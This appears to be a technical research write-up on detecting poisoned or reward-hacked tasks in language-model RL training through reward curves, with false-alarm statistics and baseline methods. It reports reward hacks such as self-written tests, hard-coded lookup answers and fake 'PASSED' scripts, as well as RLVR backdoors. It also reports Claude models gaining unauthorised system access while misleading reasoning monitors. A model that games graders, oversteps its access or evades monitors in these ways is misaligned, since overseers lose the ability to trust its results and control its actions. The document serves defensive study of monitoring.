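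Showing that a detector meets a strict false-positive limit takes a lot of clean data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set thresholds for transcript-reading monitors so that the monitors flagged 2% of clean, successful attempts. It had 187 such attempts on one coding benchmark and 596 on another. Even if a monitor flagged none of 187 clean examples, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 clean examples with no false alarms. For a reward-curve monitor, each example would be a whole curve, and curves that jump together wouldn't count as independent examples.

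Data from a working security team show that alarms can be technically correct and still useless for finding attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre over four years. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks, and 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The percentages count alerts rather than attacks, and the data come from one unusually open research network.

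Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21, who attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A clean jump causes the same kind of false alarm, because the pass rate really did change suddenly, but for an innocent reason.

Security teams can write exclusions, which stop a rule from raising alerts on activity of this kind (*The Exclusion Ratchet*, 2026). A laboratory could similarly set its detector to ignore every jump from a near-zero pass rate. That would remove all 499 false alarms in the example, but it would also remove the alarm on any poisoned task that jumps the same way.

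## How far do the curves of poisoned and exploited tasks overlap with clean ones?

How accurate a detector can be depends on how often poisoned and clean tasks produce the same curve. Researchers have almost no direct evidence about the curves of poisoned tasks. They know more about exploited tasks, on which the model earns reward through a flaw, and those curves can look just like the curves of honest learning.

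### How overlap limits a detector

Suppose that a detector gives every task a score. Clean tasks have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned tasks have the same spread around a higher mean, d. To catch 90% of the poisoned tasks, the detector must set its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below d. The false-positive rate is then

f = 1 − Φ(d − 1.28),

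where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 environments, 20 of them poisoned.

| Distance d | False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | about 6,100 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 24% | about 2,360 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | about 430 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.33% | about 33 | 35% |

A better way of scoring curves might increase d, but only up to a point. No score gives fewer false alarms at the same detection rate than the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a curve if the task is poisoned divided by its probability if the task is clean. A detector that already uses this ratio can improve only by using information that isn't in the curve.

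Clean tasks that jump add a second peak to the distribution of clean scores. Suppose that 5% of clean tasks jump and that their scores have the same distribution as those of poisoned tasks. A threshold that catches a share s of the poisoned tasks then also flags a share s of the clean tasks that jump, so f, the share of all clean tasks flagged, is at least 0.05s. Changing the threshold can't raise precision above the 3.9% calculated earlier, even if both groups score far from the other clean tasks.

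### Why an exploit can produce the same curve

The one-task model of learning gives a reason to expect a large overlap, because its equations don't depend on why the grader accepts a rollout. In the model, an exploit that works in 0.01% of rollouts has the same escape time as a legitimate method with the same success rate, and both produce the same jump after a long plateau.

The general cause, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that a grader reduces many different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward.

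A poisoned task need not have an unusual curve. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, mixing about 2% poisoned data into the training set left performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, so scores on those tasks would have given little warning. No published study appears to compare the reward curves of individual poisoned tasks with those of similar clean ones, so the distance d for poison is unknown.

### Abrupt reward hacking in early simulations

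Before it became common to train language models with verifiable rewards, researchers studied reward hacking in simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine altered reward functions for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and for an Atari game. They trained agents on these rewards and separately measured the true reward, which represented what the designers wanted. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

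In one of the traffic simulations, small models let a car merge onto a highway by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed, which earned the models more reward, but left the car's passengers stuck.

Pan and colleagues found these abrupt changes by comparing trained models of different sizes, so the changes don't show that a single model's reward curve would jump during training. When the researchers instead varied training time in the Atari game, the true reward at first rose along with the altered reward and later fell.

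They also proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy (an agent whose behaviour people have checked) and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. The detector should notice when true reward starts to fall, while raising few false alarms about harmless policies. Their detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions.

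Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and guessing would give 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five subtasks, and no detector was best on all of them.

The tests were too small to establish a low false-positive rate. The best result came from nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so the measured false-positive rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even if the 89% is accurate, it corresponds to a distance d of about 1.7 in the normal example, where catching 90% of the problematic policies would mean flagging about a third of the acceptable ones.

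### When language models start to exploit a flaw

More recent studies have followed exploitation step by step as language models train. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the model could pass by supplying its own version of the tests. Exploiting the loophole earned the same full reward as a correct solution.

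The onset of hacking was defined as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits. Exploits that were rare at first could spread rapidly, and a model that exploited the loophole more often before training could still reach the onset later than one that exploited it less often.

The onset also varied between runs with identical settings. For each of eight training set-ups, the researchers compared the median onset of five runs with that of five others. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% in the least predictable set-up. In one set-up they were identical, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset. The researchers recorded the final step for such runs. Without that set-up, the average difference is about 27%.

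Changes to the training procedure also moved the onset. Using more rollouts per problem could make it earlier, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Changing the order of the problems could delay it substantially. The number of rollouts and the other tasks in training also affect when a clean task leaves its plateau, so the timing of a jump is weak evidence of its cause.

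Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, likewise found that hacking started at different times in different runs. They used ten random seeds for each setting. Without countermeasures, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten runs on a hard set of programming problems. On an easier set, it did so in six of ten runs, starting about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference.

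A model can therefore exploit the same flaw in one run but not in another. Chakma and colleagues found similar variation in clean tasks, where the same prompt can earn reward under one seed but not under another. The two hacking studies used very similar problems and the same main loophole, so they are not fully independent evidence. Both measured when hacking began across whole batches of problems, so individual tasks may have changed more abruptly or at different times.

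Exploitation can also develop gradually. Wang and colleagues studied six hacked runs in which a language model judge awarded the reward, and exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. When they dated each onset with 12 combinations of thresholds, the dates spanned 4 steps in the sharpest run and 142 in the most gradual one. The exploit in the most gradual run required a rigid answer format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

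After the onset, the training reward kept climbing while a second score, without the planted bias, levelled off or fell. To a monitor tracking only the training reward, the model would have appeared to keep improving. The researchers could see the divergence because they had built the second score into the experiment, which a laboratory with only one grader per task would not have.

### Can a detector tell planted patterns from natural ones?

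*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can find planted patterns without assumptions about the data or the attack. The paper studies backdoor attacks on image classifiers, in which someone adds a pattern to a few training images so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when it saw a hat on something else. But adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball" even if nobody has tampered with the training data. Both objects have the same kind of effect on the model, and only the history of the data shows that someone planted the hat.

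According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every existing defence depends on an assumption and can fail when it is false. Some defences assume, for example, that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations. Others assume that poisoned images don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a more effective backdoor, and there would be no basis for singling out the planted one.

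Very different tasks can produce the same reward curve. Clean tasks can jump without an attacker, and those jumps look like what a detector is searching for. Flagging jumps is therefore reliable only if clean tasks rarely jump. Jumps were rare in the held-out mathematics problems that Chen and colleagues tested, but not in the HAS puzzles in DELTA.

The strongest-feature assumption does not carry over from images to reinforcement learning tasks. For images, a feature's strength is directly related to how well the attack works. The size of a jump in a task's curve measures only how much the model improved on that task, not how training on it changed the model's behavior elsewhere. A clean HAS puzzle that the model went from never solving to mastering would get one of the highest possible scores, even though it did no harm.

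Comparing models trained with and without a task would be a closer equivalent. Deng and colleagues estimate something similar with a simulator fitted to their training runs. It estimates how much more a model exploits other problems after being rewarded for an exploit on one. The problems with the largest estimated effect had rollouts with shortcuts or hard-coded answers, which were not simply the most common failures. But fitting the simulator requires knowing which rollouts are exploits, and a plain reward log doesn't record this.

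Khaddaj and colleagues show that a detector needs assumptions, but their result doesn't rule out assumptions that hold. Checking the labels on the hat pictures would reveal nothing, because the labels were correct. Reinforcement learning tasks allow other checks. For a programming task, for example, an engineer can run the grader on a solution known to be right and on one known to be wrong.

### A jump on a task with no legitimate solution

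Suppose a bug report asks for one behaviour and the hidden tests require the opposite. Honest attempts to do what the report asks will have a pass rate of zero throughout training. If the pass rate jumps late in training and stays high, the cause can't be honest learning. The model may have found a way around the tests, or it may have learned to satisfy them by ignoring the report.

The same curve would be weak evidence on an ordinary task. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of tasks contain an exploit, that 90% of those tasks jump because of it, and that 5% of the remaining tasks jump through honest learning. The probability that a given jump comes from an exploit is

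0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If reviewers know that the task has no legitimate solution, honest jumps are impossible and the probability that a jump came from an exploit rises to 100%. If they are only 90% sure, the probability is about 65%, assuming that exploits are equally common in solvable and unsolvable tasks.

Repeated failure doesn't show that a task is unsolvable. The model had always failed one task until Zhang and colleagues clarified its bug report, which made it easy. A few scattered passes don't show exploitation either, since an unreliable grader sometimes accepts wrong work by accident. Passes suggest exploitation when reviewers have good reasons to think that no solution exists and the pass rate stays high over many readings.

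Even then, the jump shows only that something is wrong with the reward, not that anyone sabotaged it. For example, a mathematics problem may have a wrong reference answer because of a typing error, and the model may learn to give that answer.

A model can learn to exploit a solvable task. Every problem in the hard set used by Wong and colleagues had a reference solution that passed all the tests, yet the model learned to exploit the loophole in every run that had no countermeasures.

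## Which baselines allow for the natural variation?

A baseline is the description of normal behaviour that a monitor compares a task against. A rise from a 1% to a 90% pass rate looks extraordinary if the baseline is a task that never changes, but it may be ordinary among other tasks that the model is learning. A better baseline can remove false alarms caused by chance, repeated checking or ordinary learning. However, a baseline that counts clean jumps as normal will also count poisoned tasks as normal if they jump in the same way.

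Suppose a clean task jumps from 1% to 90%, and each reading uses 16 rollouts. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the observed results have a probability below 0.135% under its baseline. This threshold is the nominal false-positive rate used earlier.

### Exact probabilities for lucky successes

The normal approximation works badly near zero, but a monitor doesn't need it. If the true pass rate is p, the exact probability of at least k successes in 16 rollouts is

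P(at least k) = Σ C(16, j) p^j (1 − p)^(16−j), summed from j = k to 16.

The monitor can raise an alarm only when this probability is below 0.135%. At a pass rate of 1%, an alarm then requires three successes, which happen by chance on 0.05% of checks. The three-standard-deviation rule requires only two and gives a false alarm on 1.1% of checks. At a pass rate of 0.5%, the exact rule cuts the false alarm rate from 7.7% to 0.007%.

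In practice the monitor has to estimate p from earlier readings. A beta-binomial distribution allows for the uncertainty in that estimate by averaging the binomial formula over the plausible values of p. If pass rates in the whole collection follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, then after s successes in m attempts at a task, the distribution of p for that task is Beta(a + s, b + m − s). With the Beta(0.5, 1) example from earlier and ten readings of zero, the next reading has a 4.6% chance of containing at least one success, a 0.3% chance of at least two and a 0.02% chance of at least three. An alarm again takes three successes, whereas the median-based rule needed only one.

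Repeated checks need a further correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 200 checks at 0.135%, the monitor can divide that figure by 200 to get the limit for each check. At a known pass rate of 1%, an alarm then requires five successes.

After the jump, a typical reading contains 14 or 15 successes. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the chance of 14 or more is about 10^−26, so a test using exact probabilities would still raise an alarm. In the example of 10,000 environments, exact probabilities would remove the alarms caused by luck but leave all 499 caused by clean jumps.

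### Where tasks end up, given where they started

To avoid flagging real learning as poisoning, a baseline has to describe how much pass rates on clean tasks usually rise. A task's starting pass rate is a weak predictor of that rise. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested models on the same prompts before and after verifiable-reward training. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, a model trained from it, solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Luck can't explain the difference, because when Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves of 64, the first problem had 53 successes in one half and 52 in the other, while the second had none in either.

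The baseline therefore needs a whole distribution of later pass rates for each starting rate. In one of Yang's models, the average later rate T depends on the starting rate p through

ln(T/(1 − T)) = β ln(p/(1 − p)) + γ,

and the later rates of individual prompts follow a Beta(Tφ, (1 − T)φ) distribution. When φ is small, prompts that started level end up far apart. The model also allows some prompts to drop to zero. Yang fitted it to half of the attempts made after training and used it to predict the other half, and on nearly every dataset it did much better than a single curve linking starting and later rates.

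For a small Qwen model trained with GRPO for 100 updates, Yang estimated β = 0.85, γ = 1.21 and φ = 1.4. With these values, a prompt that starts at 1% ends at about 6% on average. Its chance of reaching 90% is roughly 0.4%, compared with 27% for a prompt that starts at 30%. Because 0.4% is above 0.135%, the monitor would not raise an alarm if a prompt jumped from 1% to 90%.

A baseline fitted to a different training run might raise an alarm. The values fitted to ProRL give a chance of about 0.1%, just low enough for an alarm. Those for DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, give about one in a billion.

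These tail probabilities depend more on the assumed Beta shape than on observed jumps. Of the 1,060 competition problems in the ProRL and DeepScaleR comparisons, the starting model solved only 27 exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL never solved 44% of those. On the rest, the success rate rose by a median factor of seven to about 5%, still far short of mastery.

The prompts were also mostly outside the training data, where jumps may be rarer. Because the model compares only two points in time, it can't distinguish a climb over 1,000 steps from a leap over ten. A laboratory could fit its own version to tasks it trains on, testing at shorter intervals, but this would take many rollouts. Yang's GRPO comparison used 512,000, with 256 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts both before and after training. Even 256 attempts per prompt can't separate the hardest tasks from one another.

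### How long clean tasks wait

Survival models describe when a jump happens. Statisticians developed them to study the time until events such as death or equipment failure. Their basic quantity is the hazard, which is the share of tasks that jump at the next step among those that have not yet jumped. Tasks that never jump still count in the calculation for as long as the monitor tracks them.

Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 tasks by step 50. Engineers then withdraw 30 unsolved tasks, and the model solves 12 of the remaining 60 by step 100. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method, multiplies the shares that stayed unsolved in each period, so it puts the share still unsolved at step 100 at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Discarding the withdrawn tasks would give 69%, and counting them as unsolved would give 78%. Like the corrected Hill estimate, the Kaplan–Meier estimate fails if engineers withdrew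 the tasks because they looked hopeless.

The choice of event matters more than the method. A first success can come long before mastery, so a more useful event would be the first time the pass rate stays above, say, 80% for two consecutive readings.

Whether a late jump looks strange then depends on the tail of the waiting-time distribution. Suppose a task jumps after 1,000 steps, and the median wait for clean tasks is 40. If waits longer than 10 steps follow a power law with exponent 0.5, 10% of them last more than 1,000 steps, so this jump is unremarkable. An exponential model with the same median would put the probability at about one in 34 million, so a detector that used it would flag every late jump.

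A survival model also has to allow for tasks that the trained model never learns. In Yang's comparison, ProRL failed every attempt on 33 of the 1,060 problems that its starting model had sometimes solved. Over 99% of those attempts ended normally with an answer, often the same wrong one. On nine similar problems, ProRL reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Counting such problems as merely slow to learn will make the survival model overestimate how many jumps should happen late in training.

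Chakma and colleagues found that many prompts stayed flat under some random seeds but not others, so the waiting times should come from several runs. Even then, a survival model tests only the timing, so a poisoned task that jumps after an ordinary wait will pass.

### Clean curves at the same point in training

Normal behaviour can change over time, and a detector that ignores this may be responding to elapsed time rather than to a fault. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) show this with an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault about a third of the way through each attempt and tested eight detectors. One detector measured how quickly similar trajectories drifted apart. Its AUROC was 90% when they compared scores from before and after the fault, but 54%, barely better than guessing, when they compared faulty attempts with clean ones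 at the same time steps. Its scores tended to rise late in an attempt whether or not anything was wrong.

For reward curves, a baseline could compare each task with clean tasks at the same training step. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length, performance jumped across tasks, so a jump on any one task at that step would no longer be suspicious.

Suppose that 250 of the 9,980 clean environments jump within 20 steps of each other because the model has just learned a skill they share. A jump in that period has a probability of 2.5% and raises no alarm. If only five clean environments jump in a later period of the same length, the probability is 0.05%, and the same curve raises an alarm. A clean task would therefore look suspicious if the model happened to learn it alone, and a poisoned task could go undetected if it jumped at the same time as many clean ones.

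The clean curves could come from an earlier run or from other tasks in the current one. Mittag and colleagues could match attempts closely because their agent was fixed and they reran it from the same random seed. During training, though, step 200 of one run may correspond to step 300 of another, since the model, the mixture of tasks and the seed all affect progress. Curves from other tasks in the same run reflect the same changes in the weights, but perhaps nobody has checked that those tasks are clean.

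The spacecraft experiments also show that a cautious threshold can delay detection. The detector with the best average ranking had an AUROC of 87%, but it raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest one in a set of clean data. Its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334, counting attempts with no alarm as 334. Another detector, with an AUROC of 84%, set its threshold at a high percentile of the clean scores and took 49 steps on average.

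### Ranking a task among clean ones

Another way to set a threshold is to count how many clean curves look at least as strange as the new one. Conformal p-values do this without assuming any particular distribution. In the standard formula, which *ConfHit* (2026) sets out for a single new example, the count becomes

p = (1 + number of reference curves at least as strange) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of reference curves. If no reference curve is as strange, p is 1/(n + 1), and it can't be any smaller. With 99 references, the lowest possible value is 1%. A 0.1% level needs 999.

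Suppose that 5% of clean tasks jump to mastery and that their starting pass rates follow the Beta(0.5, 1) example. About 0.55% of clean tasks will then jump by at least 36 standard deviations, the size of the jump from 1% to 90%. About five or six of the 999 references will have jumps this large, so the task that went from 1% to 90% has a p of about 0.65% and raises no alarm. The same method would flag the task if clean jumps were so rare that the references included none.

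The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new clean curve and the references would not change their joint distribution. References from a different model or supplier may break this condition. A family of tasks that jump together, such as the HAS puzzles in DELTA, may also break it.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that a laboratory testing thousands of tasks can use the p-values to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are false alarms. In the usual procedure, the monitor sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N, and flags those k tasks. Here N is the number of tasks and α is the permitted share of false alarms. With 10,000 tasks and a permitted share of 10%, flagging 20 tasks requires p-values of 0.02% or lower, which takes at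 least 4,999 clean references. If half of the alarms may be false, 999 are enough. In both cases, poisoned tasks must look stranger than nearly all the clean references to be flagged.

The p-values are valid only on average over possible reference sets. All the tests share one set, so if it contains few extreme jumps, they will all raise too many false alarms. A monitor that flags anything that exceeds all 999 references has an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, but about one reference set in 20 will give a rate above 0.3%. Bates and colleagues also provide a stricter method whose p-values are valid for the specific reference set being used.

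### Extrapolating beyond the references

Extreme-value theory offers a way to set a stricter threshold than the number of references would otherwise permit. It relies on a theorem that *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) compares to the central limit theorem, with extreme values in place of averages. For many common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share p_u of clean scores exceeds u, the threshold for a false-positive rate α is

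threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × ((α/p_u)^(−ξ) − 1).

The method in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 scores in that group. For reward curves, this would mean about 1,500 clean references. The telemetry study used a false-positive rate of 1%, which puts the threshold within the range of observed scores. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/N, where N is the number of reference scores, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

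Extrapolating much further into the tail depends heavily on ξ. In the example where 5% of clean tasks jump, the top 2% of scores start at about nine standard deviations, σ is about 10 and ξ is 1. The threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate is then about 2,000 standard deviations. If the fitted ξ were 0.5, the threshold would be about 270, and at 1.5 it would be nearly 19,000. With only 30 scores to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.37, so the fit could easily give either of those values.

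A higher cut-off u makes the approximation less biased, as *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) points out, but leaves fewer scores to fit. The fit can also fail, as it did for some methods in the industrial study. If clean jumps make up much less than 2% of the scores, most of the top 2% will be lucky successes, and their tail will give little information about how large a real jump can be.

Even a baseline that fits perfectly can produce a threshold too high to be useful. In the same example, keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% requires a threshold of about 200 standard deviations. The jump from 1% to 90% scores 36 standard deviations, so it correctly raises no alarm, but the monitor would also miss every poisoned task that starts above 0.04%.

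### Resampling whole curves

Readings from one task depend on each other, and a monitor usually checks them many times. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) handles both problems with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples recorded data. The method is meant to detect when a trained agent starts to perform worse, for example because its environment has changed.

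The procedure starts with recorded rewards from normal episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt by the agent. It draws whole episodes at random and joins them into a simulated history, which preserves the dependence between rewards within each episode. It then runs every planned check on this history and records the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, it sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of the simulated histories, such as 5%, would trigger an alarm.

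Greenberg and Mannor tested it on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. They recorded 3,000 to 10,000 normal episodes for each, though 300 gave reasonable results for the cheetah. When they set the target false alarm rate at 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, the actual rate stayed close to 5%, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed. They measured this rate on only 100 test sequences per environment, which is too few to verify a target as low as 0.2%.

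They also tried several ways of scoring the rewards. Tripling the penalty for the pendulum's movements never triggered a test based on the mean reward. Tests that gave less weight to the noisiest parts of an episode detected even small increases every time, usually within a few episodes. But these tests performed poorly when the researchers lengthened the pendulum, because some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running several tests in parallel gave better results.

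In a blog post about the work, Greenberg lists two main assumptions, that episodes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the reference data are valid. The agent also stays fixed, whereas during training its weights change at every step, so successive readings from a task are not interchangeable episodes. A monitor could instead treat each clean task's entire reward curve as one episode. It would run all 200 checks on each sampled curve, record the largest score and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed.

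This would correct for repeated checks and for the dependence between readings. But at a target of 5% per curve, about 499 of the 9,980 clean environments would still raise an alarm, the same number as before. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the target would have to be about 0.2%. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example with 5% of clean tasks jumping, that target puts the threshold at about 100 standard deviations. The jump from 1% to 90% would then raise no alarm, and neither would any jump by a poisoned task that started above 0.16%.

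Resampling also can't create a kind of jump that is missing from the recorded curves. If tasks in the same family tend to jump together, the monitor should resample whole families.

### Signs that an honest jump was coming

The other baselines use only reward curves. A monitor could also check for evidence that the model was about to learn the task legitimately.

One such sign is recent mastery of slightly easier tasks, as in the multiplication experiments by Huang and colleagues. If a model jumps to 90% on seven-digit multiplication just after mastering six digits, the jump is expected. If it still fails at five digits, someone should check how it is passing. In other subjects, it is harder to say which tasks are closely related. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, since the equally difficult REGEX and COMPR puzzles in DELTA did not prepare the model equally well for HAS.

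Rising partial credit is another possible sign, although on PREPEND it never led to a full pass. It can also precede an exploit, because a model could pass the tests one by one by writing the expected outputs into its program.

The third candidate is the early uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues measured in failed attempts. They did not test whether it separates honest solutions from exploits.

The value of any of these signs depends on how often it appears before poisoned jumps, which is unknown. Suppose the monitor ignores jumps when the sign is present, and this filters out 80% of the 499 clean jumps. If it also filters out 20% of the 18 poisoned jumps that the detector catches, about 100 false alarms and 14 correct alarms remain, and precision rises from 3.5% to about 13%. If it filters out 80% of those poisoned jumps instead, precision stays at 3.5%.

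Early uncertainty would do little to distinguish clean jumps from poisoned ones, even on a favourable assumption. Suppose it ranked a random pair of one clean and one poisoned jump correctly 61% of the time, the same rate it achieved in separating problems about to be solved from the rest. If its values were normally distributed, a rule that dismissed 80% of clean jumps as natural would also dismiss about 67% of poisoned ones, and precision would be under 6%.

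An attacker could also fake some of these signs, for example by supplying easier versions of a poisoned task for the model to learn first.

### When the reference data go wrong

Most of these baselines are built from earlier data, which can become outdated when the training procedure changes. In Yang's experiments, raising the maximum answer length from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens cut one starting model's share of unfinished answers from 31% to 6%. Since unfinished answers counted as failures, a baseline recorded at the shorter limit would understate the model's starting ability. More random sampling also raised the fitted slope between starting and later pass rates from 1.67 to 2.40 for one trained model, using a simpler version of the transition model.

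The references may also contain poison. If 0.2% of a supplier's tasks are poisoned and the laboratory picks 999 tasks at random as references, there is an 86% chance that at least one is poisoned, and on average two will be. Suppose that poisoned curves look alike and are stranger than all clean ones. Without poison in the reference set, a new poisoned task would always get the lowest possible p-value of 0.1%. With two poisoned references, it would do so only a third of the time, because it would have to be the strangest of the three poisoned tasks.

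The laboratory could avoid this by using only tasks that its own engineers wrote or inspected closely. It would then have fewer references, and they might behave differently from the tasks it buys, which would break exchangeability. Mixing sources would at least make it harder for one supplier to define what counts as normal.

### Excusing a jump excuses its imitators

A baseline can remove most false alarms without making the remaining alarms more reliable. Suppose a baseline classifies 95% of clean jumps as normal, and poisoned tasks jump in exactly the same way. False alarms fall from 499 to about 25, but the number of poisoned environments caught also falls, from 18 to about one, so precision stays at 3.5%.

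If the same baseline suppressed the alarms for only half of the poisoned jumps, nine correct alarms would remain among about 34, and precision would rise to 26%. Whether a baseline works therefore depends on how clean and poisoned curves differ, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. To measure it, a laboratory would have to plant harmless test poison in a training run and count how many of the resulting alarms each baseline suppresses.

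The baselines correct different errors, so a monitor could combine several of them.

| Baseline | Error it removes | Result for the clean jump from 1% to 90% | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or beta-binomial probabilities | Alarms from lucky successes near zero | Alarm | Flags all rapid learning |
| Later pass rate given the starting one | Alarms on rises that are common from that start | Depends on the run used for fitting | Ignores timing and has few examples of large jumps |
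| Survival model | Alarms on jumps that are merely late | No alarm if such waits are common | Excuses any jump at an ordinary time |
| Clean curves at the same training step | Alarms from changes that affect many tasks at once | No alarm if many other tasks jump then | Flags honest tasks that jump alone |
| Ranking among clean curves | Errors from assuming the wrong distribution | No alarm if the references include enough similar jumps | Needs many independent, comparable references |
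| Extreme-value threshold | The limit that the number of references sets on strictness | No alarm at a 0.1% level in the example | Depends on an uncertain tail shape |
| Bootstrap of whole curves | Extra alarms from repeated checks and dependent readings | Alarm at a 5% target, none at 0.2% | Misses kinds of jump absent from the references |
| Signs of an honest jump | Alarms on jumps that other evidence made likely | No alarm if the signs are present | May excuse exploits that show the same signs |

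## What should follow an alarm, and what do wrong alarms cost?

Reviewers need evidence from outside the reward curve to find the cause of a jump. They can read rollouts from before and after the jump, regrade them with an independent checker, confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. These checks are listed roughly from least to most effort, and it makes sense to start with the easiest because most alarms are false when poison is rare. In the example of 10,000 environments, reviewers would face 517 alarms, of which only 18 would be correct.

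### Reading rollouts from both sides of the jump

A reviewer might compare ten failed rollouts from the plateau with ten successful ones from after the jump. If the model used to misread a file format and now reads it correctly, it has probably just learned the task. Exploits look more like two patches described in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). One made an exception for the exact path the test checked, and the other recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 147 environments and also lists lookup tables among its reward hacks, along with solutions that the model could recover from the environment itself.

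The environment may have caused the failures. In *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W recommends sorting failed attempts by whether the model or the surrounding software caused them, and repairing the software first if it causes more than 5% of failures. If an engineer fixed such a fault at the step where the pass rate jumped, investigators can use the change log to explain the jump.

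Searching the text for known tricks takes even less effort than reading it. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that a search of five training logs found no code that printed a fake "passed" message, skipped the tests or exited early. The paper also points out that mean reward never showed the sudden step that a discovered exploit would produce. This second argument is weaker, because exploitation can spread gradually, as it did in some of the runs studied by Wang, Hao and colleagues.

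Both methods require saved rollouts. Chakma and colleagues could not check whether their model's rewarded answers contained good reasoning, because they had not saved the answers. A laboratory that saves only the rewards loses the check that takes the least effort.

Language models can do much of the reading. In a later assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic describes a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. Anthropic was looking for security incidents rather than reward hacking, but a laboratory could filter rollouts from flagged tasks in the same way.

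However, a model's written reasoning can mislead an automated reader. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of the incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the model's environment as simulated. Reviewers should therefore check which commands a model ran and which files it changed, as well as how it explained those actions.

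Poison may be harder to spot than an exploit. A poisoned programming task could reward code that works but opens a security hole, so every successful rollout would seem to solve the task. The reviewer would have to notice that the successful rollouts share a property the prompt doesn't require.

### Grading the same rollouts again

Adding a second grader helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs a collection of programming tasks whose original tests ran in the same sandbox the agent had just used. A scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The repaired version applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. This stops tampering outside the patch, but catching a cheat inside the patch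 takes different tests.

Rajan used a language model to write such tests. For each task, the model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, dropped any input that gave inconsistent results, and then ran the script on the patch under review. The experiment covered 873 patches from an open coding model's training data. All had passed their original tests but differed in text from the reference solution.

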